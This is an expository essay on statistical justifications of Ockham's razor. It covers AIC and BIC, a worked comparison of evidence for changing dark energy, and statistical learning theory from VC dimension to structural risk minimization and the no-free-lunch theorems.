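Suppose a quantity has a true mean of 0.1, and each reading of it has noise of variance 1. A simple model fixes the mean at 0, and a more complex one estimates it by averaging the readings. Guessing 0 gives a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01 for any number of readings. The average of n readings has no systematic error, but it varies from sample to sample, and its expected squared error is 1/n. With 10 readings that is 0.1, ten times the error of guessing 0. With 50 readings it is 0.02. The two errors are equal at 100 readings, and the more complex model does better only with more than 100.

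An investigator might be certain that the mean is not exactly 0, because hardly any two things in nature are exactly equal. Even so, she would do better to predict with 0 until she has 100 readings. Predicting with the true mean, 0.1, would be better still, but she doesn't know it.

Grünwald uses this idea to answer the computer scientist Geoffrey Webb, who asked what use simple models are in a complex world. He reads Ockham's razor as a strategy, "choose simple models at small sample sizes", not as a claim that simple models are more likely to be true. He says a strategy can be clever or stupid, but not true or false. His tutorial explains minimum description length, a method that Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. It adds the length of a hypothesis's description to the length of the data's description when encoded with that hypothesis, and selects the hypothesis with the smallest total.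 A more complex curve takes longer to describe but leaves smaller errors to record, so the method moves to more complex curves as the data accumulate.

In his example, the true law is the exponential function eˣ for x between −1 and 1, plus noise. No polynomial equals this function, so every hypothesis on the list is false. But polynomials of high enough degree come as close to it as we like, and minimum description length converges to it by raising the degree as the sample grows. If the noise has variance 1 and the readings are evenly spread, a squared term begins to improve predictions at about 40 readings, a cubed term at about 1,400, and a fourth power at about 90,000. Someone with 500 readings should therefore use a quadratic, even though writing the true law exactly would take infinitely many terms.

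This justification of simple models is methodological, since it holds even if none of them is true. One limit is that it covers only the range of the readings. For example, the quadratic that best fits the exponential function for x between −1 and 1 gives about 66 at x = 10, where the exponential function is about 22,000.

The argument also favours models with few free constants, whatever values the fixed constants have. In the example with a mean of 0.1, a model that fixes the mean at 0.2 has the same squared error as one that fixes it at 0. If the true mean were 1, guessing 0 would be no better than using a single reading. So the argument explains why fixing a constant can beat estimating it, but the investigator needs another reason to fix it at 0, such as having found similar quantities to be small.

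### Akaike's criterion

In practice the investigator doesn't know the true mean, so she cannot calculate when the simple model stops being better. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published a way to estimate this from the data.

The polynomial table contains the main idea. The fit to the old readings is too flattering by 2k/n, the difference between 1 + k/n and 1 − k/n. Since this depends only on the number of constants and the number of readings, one can correct for it without knowing the true law. Statisticians usually measure fit by the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data. For normal noise of variance 1, each reading's log-likelihood is a fixed number minus half its squared gap, so the correction becomes k/n per reading. Akaike proved that the same correction holds approximately for a wide range of models when samples are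 large. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his result in this form:

estimated predictive accuracy = (1/n) × (log-likelihood of the best-fitting member − k).

Predictive accuracy here means the average log-likelihood per reading that the fitted model would achieve on new data from the same source. The estimate is unbiased, so its errors average out to zero over many samples. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is the rule of choosing the model with the highest estimate. An extra parameter must therefore raise the log-likelihood by more than 1. Statisticians usually express this as twice the gain exceeding 2.

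This threshold fits the earlier example. When the investigator leaves the mean open instead of fixing it at 0, twice the gain is n times the square of the readings' average. If the true mean is 0.1, this averages 0.01n + 1, which reaches 2 at 100 readings, where the more complex model begins to predict better. But the estimate from any one sample can be far off. With 100 readings, twice the gain exceeds 2 only about 35% of the time.

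The philosopher Malcolm Forster and Sober brought AIC into the debate about Ockham's razor in 1994. They argued that Akaike's theorem explains why scientists often prefer a straight line to a parabola that fits slightly better. The parabola's extra constant has probably fitted some noise, and the theorem gives how much accuracy this loses on average. It also explains why simplicity matters less in large samples, since a real improvement in fit grows with the number of readings while the penalty stays the same. In *The probabilistic turn*, Sober holds that only two attempts to justify the razor by probability theory succeeded, one Bayesian and one frequentist. The frequentist one is based on Akaike's work and does not use the probability that a hypothesis is true.

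### Prediction, truth and models made to measure

One objection to Forster and Sober's argument is that the number of parameters depends on how one writes a model, since a single number can store both constants of a line if we alternate their digits. Forster and Sober reply that k is the dimension of the family of curves. Lines form a two-dimensional family, just as the points on a map do, and alternating the digits doesn't change this, because lines that are close together can get numbers that are far apart.

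Kelly objects that the argument is about prediction, not truth. Under the argument, someone with 50 readings should predict as if the mean were 0, even if they knew for certain that it was not. The argument therefore cannot be a reason to believe the simple hypothesis. Forster and Sober accept this, and claim only that simplicity is a guide to predictive accuracy when data are noisy.

Akaike's theorem is still useful because it gives a reason, at least on average, to rely on a theory's next prediction. Fitzpatrick complained that the efficiency theorem gives no such reason. But Akaike's theorem covers only new data that arise in the same way as the old. The chemist who measured an impurity in months one to three could use AIC to predict further readings from those months, but not the level in month ten. Nor does the theorem cover the effects of an intervention, such as banning ashtrays.

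A more technical objection, the subfamily problem, is that one could define a model after seeing the data. Suppose 100 readings average 0.13. Twice the gain from leaving the mean open is 100 × 0.13² = 1.69, which is less than 2, so an investigator using AIC would fix the mean at 0. Now suppose someone proposes the model "the mean is exactly 0.13". It has no free constants, so AIC gives it no penalty, and it fits as well as any mean can. AIC would therefore rank it above both of the others. Similarly, the degree-9 polynomial that passes through ten readings could be treated as a family with one member. It would fit perfectly and have no penalty, so AIC would no longer prevent overfitting.

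Defenders of AIC can reply that the theorem assumes a model chosen independently of the data. If someone had proposed 0.13 before the first reading, its fit would be a fair estimate of its accuracy. If someone copies 0.13 from the readings, the fit is too good by 1 on average, which is exactly AIC's penalty for an adjustable mean. A model copied from the data should therefore get the same penalty as the family it came from.

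This deals with the cheat, but someone could still list every possible mean in advance as a separate model. Each model's estimated accuracy would then be unbiased, but the highest of many unbiased estimates is usually too high, much as the best record among a thousand people guessing coin tosses exaggerates that person's skill. Choosing the model with the highest estimate would give 0.13 again. Users of AIC must therefore compare only a modest number of models, and Akaike's theorem doesn't help them decide which.

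According to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, most philosophers now think the lessons of AIC are limited. AIC does not explain, for example, why astronomers should have preferred Copernicus's system to Ptolemy's. The paper is an attempt to find a firmer justification in structural risk minimization, a related method from machine learning.

### A fixed threshold or a rising one

The main rival to AIC is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which the statistician Gideon Schwarz derived in 1978 as a large-sample approximation to the Bayesian comparison of hypotheses. In that comparison, the penalty for an extra parameter grows with the sample size n, because the data are compatible with a smaller and smaller part of the parameter's prior range. To justify one extra parameter under BIC, twice the gain in log-likelihood must exceed ln n, the natural logarithm of n, rather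 than 2 as under AIC.

Even a useless parameter improves the fit a little by fitting noise. In large samples, twice the gain in log-likelihood from such a parameter follows a known distribution (the square of a standard normal variable), so we can calculate how often a useless parameter will pass a given threshold.

| Readings | AIC threshold | Chance of adding a useless parameter | BIC threshold | Chance of adding a useless parameter |
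|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 16% | 2.3 | 13% |
| 100 | 2 | 16% | 4.6 | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 16% | 6.9 | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 16% | 13.8 | 0.02% |

A researcher with 1,000 readings who tests 1,000 useless variables one at a time will keep about 157 of them with AIC and about 9 with BIC.

If the true model is on the list, BIC finds it in the limit. The chance of adding a useless parameter approaches zero because the threshold, ln n, rises with the sample size. If the parameter is needed, twice the gain in log-likelihood grows in proportion to n and eventually exceeds ln n, however small the effect is. BIC thus resembles the test in Genin's example, whose error rate also shrinks as the sample grows. AIC does not converge on the true model, because its 16% chance of adding a useless parameter never falls. Forster and Sober reply that this is not a fault in a method meant to estimate predictive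 accuracy. A useless parameter does little harm to predictions in a large sample, since its estimated value will be close to zero.

Missing a real effect can do more damage. The next table compares the two criteria in the problem of the unknown mean, with 1,000 readings. Each investigator estimates the mean as 0 if the criterion selects the simple model, and as the average of the readings otherwise. The table gives expected squared errors, in thousandths. Someone who always used the average would have an error of 1.

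| True mean | AIC leaves the mean open | BIC leaves the mean open | Error with AIC | Error with BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 0.9% | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 70% | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

BIC does better if the mean is exactly 0, and AIC does better if it is small but not 0. AIC can also do better when no model on the list is true. In Grünwald's example of the exponential function, the cubed term begins to improve predictions at about 1,400 readings. Twice its gain passes AIC's threshold of 2 on average at the same point, but does not pass BIC's threshold of ln n until about 12,000. Between 1,400 and 12,000 readings, an investigator using BIC will usually keep a quadratic that predicts worse than the cubic would.

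The statistician Yuhong Yang (2005), in *Can the Strengths of AIC and BIC Be Shared?*, proved that no method can fully combine BIC's convergence to the true model with AIC's safety in prediction. The reasoning is easiest to follow for the unknown mean.

1. Take any method that converges to the true model. If the mean is 0, its probability of choosing "zero" must approach 1 as the sample grows.
2. Now suppose the true mean is h/√n, where h is some fixed number, so that larger samples go with smaller means. Samples of n readings with this mean never become fully distinguishable from samples with a mean of 0. The method's probability of choosing "zero" therefore approaches 1 here too.
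3. When it chooses "zero", the squared error is h²/n. Someone who always used the average would have an expected error of 1/n.
4. Since h can be as large as one likes, there is no limit to how many times worse the method can do than the plain average.

With AIC, the error in this problem is never more than about 1.7 times that of the plain average. With BIC, that ratio can reach about 4 for 1,000 readings and about 8 for a million. Some compromises come close to combining the advantages of AIC and BIC. In *Almost the Best of Three Worlds*, van der Pas and Grünwald (2018) describe a criterion that converges to the true model and whose worst ratio grows only like ln(ln n), where n is the number of readings.

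Yang's result and the declines that Genin found unavoidable both arise because a mean close enough to 0 is hard to tell from 0 until the sample is large. Yang's result also partly answers the question of when to move to a more complex model, since it shows that the right threshold depends on the investigator's goal. An investigator who wants to know whether an effect exists has reason to demand more evidence as the sample grows, but one who only wants to predict the next reading does not.

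### Does dark energy change over time?

Cosmologists now face this choice. In the late 1990s, observations of exploding stars showed that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The standard model of cosmology attributes this to dark energy with a constant density, called the cosmological constant. Physicists describe dark energy by the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, written w, which is −1 at all times for a cosmological constant. The usual alternative adds two parameters:

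w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a),

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. The standard model is the special case w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0. Cosmologists proposed the formula in 2001 and 2003, long before the present data, so nobody made it to measure.

Most of the new evidence comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona, which maps millions of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left a typical spacing between galaxies, and astronomers use it as a ruler to measure distances and work out how fast the universe expanded at different times. They combine these distances with the brightness of exploding stars (supernovae) and with the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe.

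*Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) merged two large collections into one of 2,884 supernovae and compared the models on several combinations of data. The table gives twice the gain in log-likelihood from the two extra parameters, the significance in standard deviations (σ), and the Bayesian odds for someone who began with equal confidence in both models.

| Data | Twice the gain | Significance | Bayesian odds |
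|---|---|---|---|
| supernovae | 5.5 | 1.9σ | 1.4 to 1 for constant |
| supernovae and microwave background | 7.4 | 2.2σ | 6 to 1 for constant |
| supernovae and galaxy distances | 5.4 | 1.8σ | 12 to 1 for constant |
| all three | 12.4 | 3.1σ | 1.6 to 1 for changing |

The best fit to all the data has w₀ = −0.86 and wₐ = −0.60. If dark energy were constant and the error estimates were right, noise alone would produce a gain of 12.4 or more about one time in 500. A slightly different calculation that includes prior probabilities when finding the best fit gives 3.3σ.

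For two extra parameters, AIC's threshold is 4, so AIC favours dark energy that changes over time in every row. BIC's threshold is 2 ln n. If n is the number of supernovae, the threshold is about 16, and BIC favours constant dark energy in every row. The right value of n is not obvious with such different kinds of data, but the threshold would drop below 12.4 only if n were less than about 500. The full Bayesian calculation supports the two models almost equally.

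Camilleri and colleagues also tried adding a single parameter that lets w differ from −1 but keeps it constant. With all the data, this did not improve the fit at all, and the Bayesian odds were about 60 to 1 against it. An investigator who added one parameter at a time until one didn't help would have stopped there. The parameter seems useless because the supernovae and galaxy distances fit best with a value above −1 and the microwave background with one below it, so the two effects nearly cancel. Only a model in which w can change fits both, unless one of the measurements contains an unnoticed error.

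Such errors are a serious possibility. In 2025 the significance ranged from 2.8σ to 4.2σ, depending on which of three supernova collections the analysts used. Since then, researchers have corrected the calibration of one collection and the estimated masses of galaxies in the other two. The figures moved from 4.2σ to 3.2σ, from 3.8σ to 3.4σ and from 2.8σ to 3.2σ. It is encouraging that they now agree more closely, but one fell by a full standard deviation when researchers reanalysed much the same supernovae. The preference was below 3σ for two of the three collections when the South Pole Telescope team added its new map of how matter bends the microwave background (*SPT-3G D1*, 2026).

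The galaxy distances raise a similar worry. Kim, Mota and Tamosiunas (2026), in *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal*, found that the evidence in DESI's own distances depends heavily on one of seven groups of galaxies. *A Unified Tracer Analysis of DESI DR2 Baryon Acoustic Oscillations* (2026) did find that the significance stayed between 3.2σ and 3.4σ when it regrouped DESI's galaxies in two other ways.

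They measured the evidence against constant dark energy with an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 over many samples if dark energy is constant. In that case, the chance of an e-value of 20 or more is at most 5%. They calculated the e-value by averaging the likelihoods of many values of w₀ and wₐ and dividing by the likelihood of constant dark energy, which gives the same number as a Bayesian comparison. The e-value for DESI's second data release was 34. Without the one group of galaxies, it was 0.49, a value that slightly favours constant dark energy.

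The result also depended on the range of values for w₀ and wₐ that they averaged over. A narrow range gave 144, and the widest gave 4.8. Bayesian comparisons of simple and complex hypotheses are always sensitive to priors in this way, and here the choice of prior determines the conclusion. Zapata, Carrion and Garcia-Arroyo (2026), in *Early against Late*, likewise find that the preference for changing dark energy weakens once the comparison includes a penalty for the range of the priors.

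Finally, Kim and colleagues note that DESI repeats the test with each release, and each repeat is another chance for noise to push the result past the threshold. The e-values from the first two releases average 17.5, just short of the threshold of 20. They chose to average the e-values after the second release, so this isn't a clean test either, but they have now fixed the weights for the third.

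Some cosmologists are more confident than these figures suggest. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of another large galaxy survey also don't quite fit the standard theory. A person can reasonably hold such a view based on how well the different measurements agree or what they know about the instruments, but the comparison of the two models doesn't yet support it by itself.

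Predictions about the distant future need even more caution. Schilling mentions the remote possibility that the expansion will reverse and the universe will collapse. With the best-fitting values, dark energy would stop speeding up the expansion once the universe had grown to about 1.9 times its present size. But every measurement comes from light emitted when the universe was smaller than it is now (a < 1). Extending the formula to a = 1.9 is like extending the quadratic to x = 10, and neither AIC nor BIC gives any reason to trust it there.

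Leroy and Escoffier (2026), in *Télescope spatial Euclid*, expect the first results on dark energy from Europe's Euclid space telescope in mid-2027. Suppose astronomers eventually double the present data with measurements of the same kind and quality. If dark energy changes exactly as the best fit implies, twice the gain should rise from 12.4 to about 26, well above BIC's new threshold of about 17. If dark energy is constant, it should fall to about 7 on average. That is still above AIC's threshold of 4, so an investigator using AIC would probably keep choosing the false model for a while.

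## What does statistical learning theory prove about trading fit for simplicity?

Akaike's correction is right on average in large samples, but it puts no limit on how badly a fitted model might predict after, say, 1,000 readings. Statistical learning theory provides such limits. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid its foundations in the Soviet Union around 1970, and it later became the standard mathematical theory of machine learning. The limits hold for samples of any size, whatever form the noise takes. They are tighter for sets of hypotheses that can fit fewer patterns, and Sterkenburg uses this fact to defend Ockham's razor in two papers, both titled *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. The first, from 2025, is about choosing a set of hypotheses, and the second, from 2026, is about trading fit for simplicity within a large set.

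### Learning to recognise a fish

Suppose conservationists want to count the seabass that swim through a narrow part of a river, an example Sterkenburg borrows from a textbook. An underwater camera photographs anything that moves, and someone labels a sample of the pictures "seabass" or "not seabass". A computer then looks for a rule that will sort new pictures, using two measurements from each one, the size of the main object and the brightness. Each picture is a point on a graph of these measurements, and each rule is a hypothesis that divides the graph into a seabass region and the rest. The boundary might be a straight line or a curve.

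A rule's sample error is the fraction of the labelled pictures that it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it will get a new picture wrong. The theory assumes that the labelled and new pictures are independent random draws from the same source, so its guarantees no longer apply if somebody moves the camera to another river. The investigator doesn't need to know anything else about the source. The theory also allows for some mistaken labels, and for cases where even the best rule has a true error well above zero.

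The investigator wants a low true error but can observe only the sample error. The two are usually close for a single rule chosen before seeing the sample. With 10,000 pictures, there is at least a 95% chance that the two errors differ by less than 0.014. But if the investigator picks the rule with the lowest sample error, that rule may have done best by luck. A margin that covers 1,000 rules at once has to be 0.023, and one that covers a million has to be 0.030. There are infinitely many straight lines, so this way of counting gives no margin for them.

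### How many patterns a set can fit

Vapnik and Chervonenkis got round this by counting the patterns of labels that the rules can produce instead of the rules. A set of rules shatters a group of pictures if, for every way of labelling the pictures, at least one rule in the set agrees with all the labels. The VC dimension of the set is the size of the largest group it shatters, or infinite if it shatters groups of every size. VC dimension is a measure of capacity, meaning how many different data patterns a set of hypotheses can fit.

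The set of all straight lines has a VC dimension of 3. Three pictures at the corners of a triangle can be labelled in eight ways, and for each of them some line puts the seabass on one side and the rest on the other. No four pictures can be separated in this way for every labelling. If they form a four-sided figure, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If one picture lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from all three. Vapnik compared VC dimension to Popper's falsifiability. The two are similar in that any four pictures could have labels that refute every line.

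For polynomial curves, the VC dimension rises with the degree, so both it and the number of free parameters rank sets of curves in the same order of simplicity. But a set of rules with only one free parameter can have an infinite VC dimension. An example is the set of rules that label a number x "yes" when sin(αx) is positive and "no" when it is negative, where α is the free parameter. These rules can fit any labelling of the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, however many points there are. One value of α that fits is π, plus 10π if the first point's label is "no", 100π if the second point's is, 1,000π if the third point's is, and so on. For the labels yes, no, yes, this gives α = 101π. Then αx is 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π at the three points, and the sines are positive, negative and positive.

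Sterkenburg prefers measuring capacity to counting parameters because capacity doesn't depend on how the rules are written. Encoding a line's two constants as one number halves the number of parameters, but the set still contains the same lines and shatters the same groups. Redescribing the data can lower the VC dimension, for example by treating each pair of pictures as one observation. But that also halves the number of observations, so the investigator gains nothing.

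However, VC dimension applies only to sets of hypotheses. A set of seven wildly wavy curves has a VC dimension of at most 2, because shattering three pictures takes eight rules. By this measure, the set is simpler than the set of all straight lines, although each curve looks more complicated than any line. Simple-looking hypotheses usually form low-capacity sets, but the theory doesn't require this.

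### The fundamental theorem

The theory's central result connects capacity to successful learning. For any set of rules, the following statements are either all true or all false.

1. The set has a finite VC dimension.
2. In a large enough sample, the sample errors of all the rules in the set are probably close to their true errors at the same time.
3. Given a large enough sample, some method will probably find a rule almost as good as the best one in the set.
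4. Choosing the rule with the lowest sample error is such a method.

How large a sample is "large enough" depends on the set and on the accuracy the investigator wants, but not on the source of the pictures. A more exact version gives the margin between sample error and true error as

c × √((VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of pictures, δ is the chance of failure that the investigator accepts, and c is a constant. Doubling the VC dimension nearly doubles the sample needed for a given margin when the VC dimension is large.

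The fourth statement follows from the second. If the margin is 0.03 and the best rule in the set has a true error of 0.10, that rule's sample error is at most 0.13. The lowest sample error in the set is therefore also at most 0.13. The rule that achieves it has a true error of at most 0.16, which exceeds the best rule's true error by no more than twice the margin.

Sterkenburg draws a "means-ends" argument from this, in the tradition of Kelly and Schulte. An investigator must choose a set of low capacity to have these guarantees. Investigators should want the guarantees, so they should keep the set simple. The argument does not assume that the best rule or the world is simple.

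The guarantees are model-relative, which means that they ensure a choice close to the best hypothesis in the set, but not that the set contains a good one. An investigator who took the advice to its limit would choose a set with a single rule, such as "no picture shows a seabass". That set has a VC dimension of 0, and the investigator could not pick the wrong rule from it. But if 30% of the pictures show seabass, the rule is wrong 30% of the time. Sterkenburg accepts that the investigator also has to use knowledge of the subject to choose a set large enough to contain a good rule.

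Dominitz and Manski quote his conclusion and object that the razor's relevance to decisions is obscure. This objection is fairer than their complaint about vagueness, which doesn't apply to VC dimension. True error counts every mistake equally, while a conservationist may care far more about overlooking seabass than about counting a few mullet as seabass. The theory can handle other ways of scoring mistakes, but the investigator has to choose one before applying the theorem.

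### Do short hypotheses predict well?

An older argument tried to justify preferring individual simple hypotheses. In 1987 the computer scientist Anselm Blumer and three colleagues claimed that the razor produces "hypotheses that with high probability will be predictive of future observations". They assumed that the labels contain no mistakes and that some rule on the list is exactly right. They measured a rule's complexity by the number of bits needed to write it down. They called a fast program an "Occam algorithm" if it always finds a rule that fits the whole sample and is much shorter than the sample. If the true rule has length L and the sample has n items, the program's rule must be no longer than Lᶜ × nᵃ, where c ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ a < 1.

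They proved that such a program learns successfully, and the main idea of the proof is a count.

1. Fewer than 2¹⁰¹ rules have a length of 100 bits or less.
2. If a rule has a true error above 5%, the probability that it fits 1,500 random pictures perfectly is at most 0.95¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻³⁴.
3. The probability that any rule of 100 bits or less has a true error above 5% and still fits all 1,500 pictures is therefore less than 2¹⁰¹ times that number, which is about 0.001.

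A program that finds a perfectly fitting rule of 100 bits or less will thus almost never find a bad one. But the argument uses only the number of short rules, so it would work equally well for any other 2¹⁰¹ rules chosen before the sample, even if each took a million bits to write. The online notebook entry *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* makes this point by numbering all the programs and keeping only some, such as those whose number is prime. Most of these are long, but the guarantee still holds because there are few of them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work Blumer and colleagues built on, had already written in 1978 that simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis".

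Pedro Domingos, another computer scientist, made the objection well known in 1999. He distinguished two versions of Occam's razor. He accepted the first, which is to prefer the simpler of two equally accurate hypotheses because simplicity is desirable in itself. He rejected the second, which is to prefer the simpler of two hypotheses with the same sample error because it will probably have a lower true error. The theorems show only that if someone picks a small set of hypotheses in advance and one of them happens to fit the data, it will probably fit new data too. They don't show which small set to pick.

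In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), the philosopher Daniel Herrmann proved a very similar theorem for a method that considers only the most complex hypotheses. He argued that if the original theorem justified Ockham's razor, this one would justify an "Anti-Occam's Razor".

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that the method Herrmann describes often doesn't exist. The same rule can have endlessly many descriptions, each longer than the last, so there may be no "most complex" hypotheses to consider. They also point out an advantage of starting with short rules. An investigator who knows nothing about the true rule will eventually include it by raising the permitted length, whereas an arbitrary collection of long rules might leave it out.

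This supports simplicity less than it seems to, because raising the permitted length is Kemeny's procedure of working down a list, and any list that puts finitely many rules before each one will work. Keinath-Esmail and Louis think description length is a convenient way to organise the search, but that any other quantity that counts up from zero would work in principle. They agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to believe short hypotheses, and suggest that Blumer and colleagues' remarks about the razor were "decorative prose".

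### Adding a penalty

Sterkenburg's first argument doesn't depend on description length, but it has a practical weakness. Investigators often know too little to be confident that a small set of rules contains a good one, and if they use a large set, the guarantees weaken or disappear. In 1974, Vapnik and Chervonenkis addressed this with structural risk minimization (SRM), a method that lets the investigator consider many sets at once.

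1. Before seeing the sample, split the large set into a list of classes, each with a finite VC dimension. Usually each class contains the one before it, as the curves of degree 2 or less contain the straight lines.
2. Give each class a weight, so that the weights add up to no more than 1.
3. For each rule, add a penalty to its sample error. The penalty is c × √((VC dimension + ln(1/weight) + ln(1/δ)) / n), using whichever class containing the rule gives the smallest value.
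4. Choose the rule with the lowest total.

The weights divide the accepted chance of failure among the classes, much as Genin's method allows the first test a loss of α/2 and the second α/4. The penalty is the margin for the class, so the total is a cautious estimate of the rule's true error. The penalty depends on the class, not on how the rule looks. As *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* points out, a simple rule found only by searching a flexible class gets the same penalty as the most wiggly rule in that class.

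SRM has two guarantees, each holding with probability at least 1 − δ. First, the chosen rule's true error is at most its sample error plus its penalty. Second, its true error exceeds that of the best rule in the whole set by at most twice the penalty for that best rule's class. The investigator can calculate the first limit from the sample. The second is harder to use because nobody knows in advance which class contains the best rule.

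SRM also converges. If the classes become rich enough to approximate every possible rule, the true error of the chosen rule approaches the lowest error that any rule could achieve, whatever the source of the data. This holds even if the best rule is very complicated and in none of the classes. But convergence is as weak a standard here as it was for Reichenbach. If the possible pictures can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, an investigator could memorise the labelled pictures and answer "not seabass" to every other. Eventually nearly every picture that turns up will be one the investigator has memorised, so this method converges too, even though it never uses the memorised pictures to classify a new one.

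Sterkenburg therefore relies on a stronger standard. For each rule in the large set, there must be a sample size beyond which the investigator will probably do almost as well as that rule. This size can differ from rule to rule but must not depend on the unknown source. SRM meets the standard, but Sterkenburg proves in an appendix that choosing the rule with the lowest sample error never does if the large set has an infinite VC dimension. The idea behind the proof is that, whatever the noise, such a set contains a rule that fits it.

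1. Suppose the sample will have 10,000 pictures. Because the VC dimension is infinite, the set shatters some group of 20,000 pictures.
2. Suppose the source draws from these 20,000 with equal probability. Each time, the label agrees with a particular rule in the set with probability 2/3 and is wrong with probability 1/3. That rule has a true error of 1/3, and no rule can do better.
3. About 6,070 of the pictures will appear exactly once in the sample, and about a third of those, or 2,020, will have the wrong label.
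4. Some rule in the set agrees with every one of these labels, including the wrong ones, so a rule with the lowest sample error has to copy them.
5. Copying 2,020 wrong labels out of 20,000 pictures raises the true error by about 0.034, from 33.3% to 36.7%.

A larger sample doesn't help, because for a sample of 100,000 pictures there is a shattered group of 200,000, and the loss is the same. Sterkenburg proves the theorem with lower figures. He shows that for every large sample size there is a source for which the method loses at least 1/48 in more than one sample out of 45.

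### A hundred classes

Both methods have guarantees for large sets with a finite VC dimension, so they can be compared there. Sterkenburg takes 100 classes, each containing the one before, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. The investigator has 10,000 labelled items, wants 95% confidence and gives every class the same weight, 1/100. Without the constant c, the error term for choosing the hypothesis with the lowest sample error in the whole set is √((100 + ln 20) / 10,000), or 0.101, wherever the best hypothesis lies. With SRM, the term for a class of VC dimension d is √((d + ln 20 + ln 100) / 10,000).

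| Class with the best hypothesis | Error term without a penalty | Error term with SRM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.029 |
| 25 | 0.101 | 0.057 |
| 50 | 0.101 | 0.076 |
| 75 | 0.101 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.101 | 0.104 |

With SRM, the term depends on the VC dimension of the class that contains the best hypothesis, plus ln 100 (about 4.6), instead of the VC dimension of the whole set. This makes the term smaller if that class is one of the first 95, and less than a third as large if it is the first. If it is the last, the term is only 2% larger. Sterkenburg compares this to a principle that Grünwald calls luckiness, in which an investigator gains a lot if lucky and loses little if not.

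Suppose the best-fitting rule in class 25 has a sample error of 0.10 and the best-fitting rule in class 100 has a sample error of 0.08. Adding the complexity penalty for each class gives totals of 0.157 and 0.184, so an investigator using SRM would choose the rule from class 25 over the one from class 100, even though it fits the sample less well.

The table gives limits on the error, and a method with a lower limit doesn't always make fewer mistakes, but it can. Suppose there are only 100 pictures, each appearing about 100 times in a sample of 10,000, and each label agrees with a rule in class 1 with probability 0.55. If class 100 shatters the pictures, an investigator who minimises sample error will follow the majority label for each one. The majority will be wrong for about 16 of them, which raises the true error from 0.450 to about 0.466. An investigator using SRM would reject that rule,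 since it improves the fit by only about 0.008 and its penalty is 0.075 higher. The loss of 0.016 is much smaller than 0.101 because the general limits have to cover the worst possible source.

Sterkenburg raises a difficulty with the argument from luck. An investigator who turned to SRM because 0.101 was too large to be useful will not be reassured that the unlucky figure is only 0.104. He answers with the first guarantee, which connects the sample error to the true error. If SRM selects a rule from an early class, a low sample error gives the investigator some reason to trust the rule, while a high one means the early classes are probably bad. If SRM selects a rule from a late class, the large penalty shows that the list suited the problem badly. In the last two cases the investigator can try a different list.

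This is a good answer to the practical question of what to do next, but the guarantees only cover what will probably happen when someone draws a sample. They don't give the probability that a particular rule is accurate given the data already seen. The guarantees also no longer hold if the investigator keeps drawing up new lists after looking at the same sample, for much the same reason that users of AIC may not invent a model to suit their readings.

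### No free lunch

Critics of any general preference for simplicity often cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s. In the simplest version, suppose there are ten possible pictures, each with one of two labels, and the investigator has seen seven of them with their correct labels. The other three can be labelled in eight ways. Whatever the investigator predicts, one labelling makes all three predictions right, three make two right, three make one right and one makes none right. Averaged over the eight labellings, every method gets half the unseen pictures right.

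*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes two scientists who choose among the same learning methods. Both test the methods by repeatedly hiding part of the data and predicting it from the rest, but one then uses the method that did best and the other uses the method that did worst. Averaged in the same way over all possible sources, the second scientist predicts new cases as well as the first. Domingos applied the same reasoning to Ockham's razor and concluded that for every domain in which the simpler hypothesis is more accurate, there is another in which the more complex one is.

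The average gives every labelling equal weight, and almost all labellings of a large number of pictures have no pattern. In those cases no class of limited capacity contains a good rule, so an investigator gains nothing by quickly finding the best rule in the class. The theorem is therefore compatible with the figures for the 100 classes, which measure how close the investigator gets to the best available rule, not how good that rule is.

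Newer versions don't use an average. A standard textbook proves one that covers any method and any sample size below half the number of possible pictures. In each case there is a source that some rule classifies perfectly, but on which the method has at least a one in seven chance of an error rate of 1/8 or more. So when there are infinitely many possible pictures, no method has the fundamental theorem's guarantee for the set of all possible rules. SRM doesn't escape this, because no list of classes with finite VC dimensions contains every rule. The classes can approximate every rule, which is enough for convergence, but then there is no limit on how long the approximation takes.

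Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) that the theorems assume a method takes only data as input, whereas many standard methods also take a set of hypotheses that expresses what the investigator already assumes. The rule "choose the straight line with the lowest sample error" will fail for some sources, as the theorems require. But "choose the hypothesis with the lowest sample error from the given set" is a general method, and it provably does nearly as well as that set allows. On this view, the theorems show that investigators need assumptions, and learning theory shows how to make good use of the ones they have.

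This is a convincing defence of learning methods, but it doesn't defend simplicity against Domingos's point, since the investigator must still get the set from somewhere else.

### Simple worlds and complex worlds

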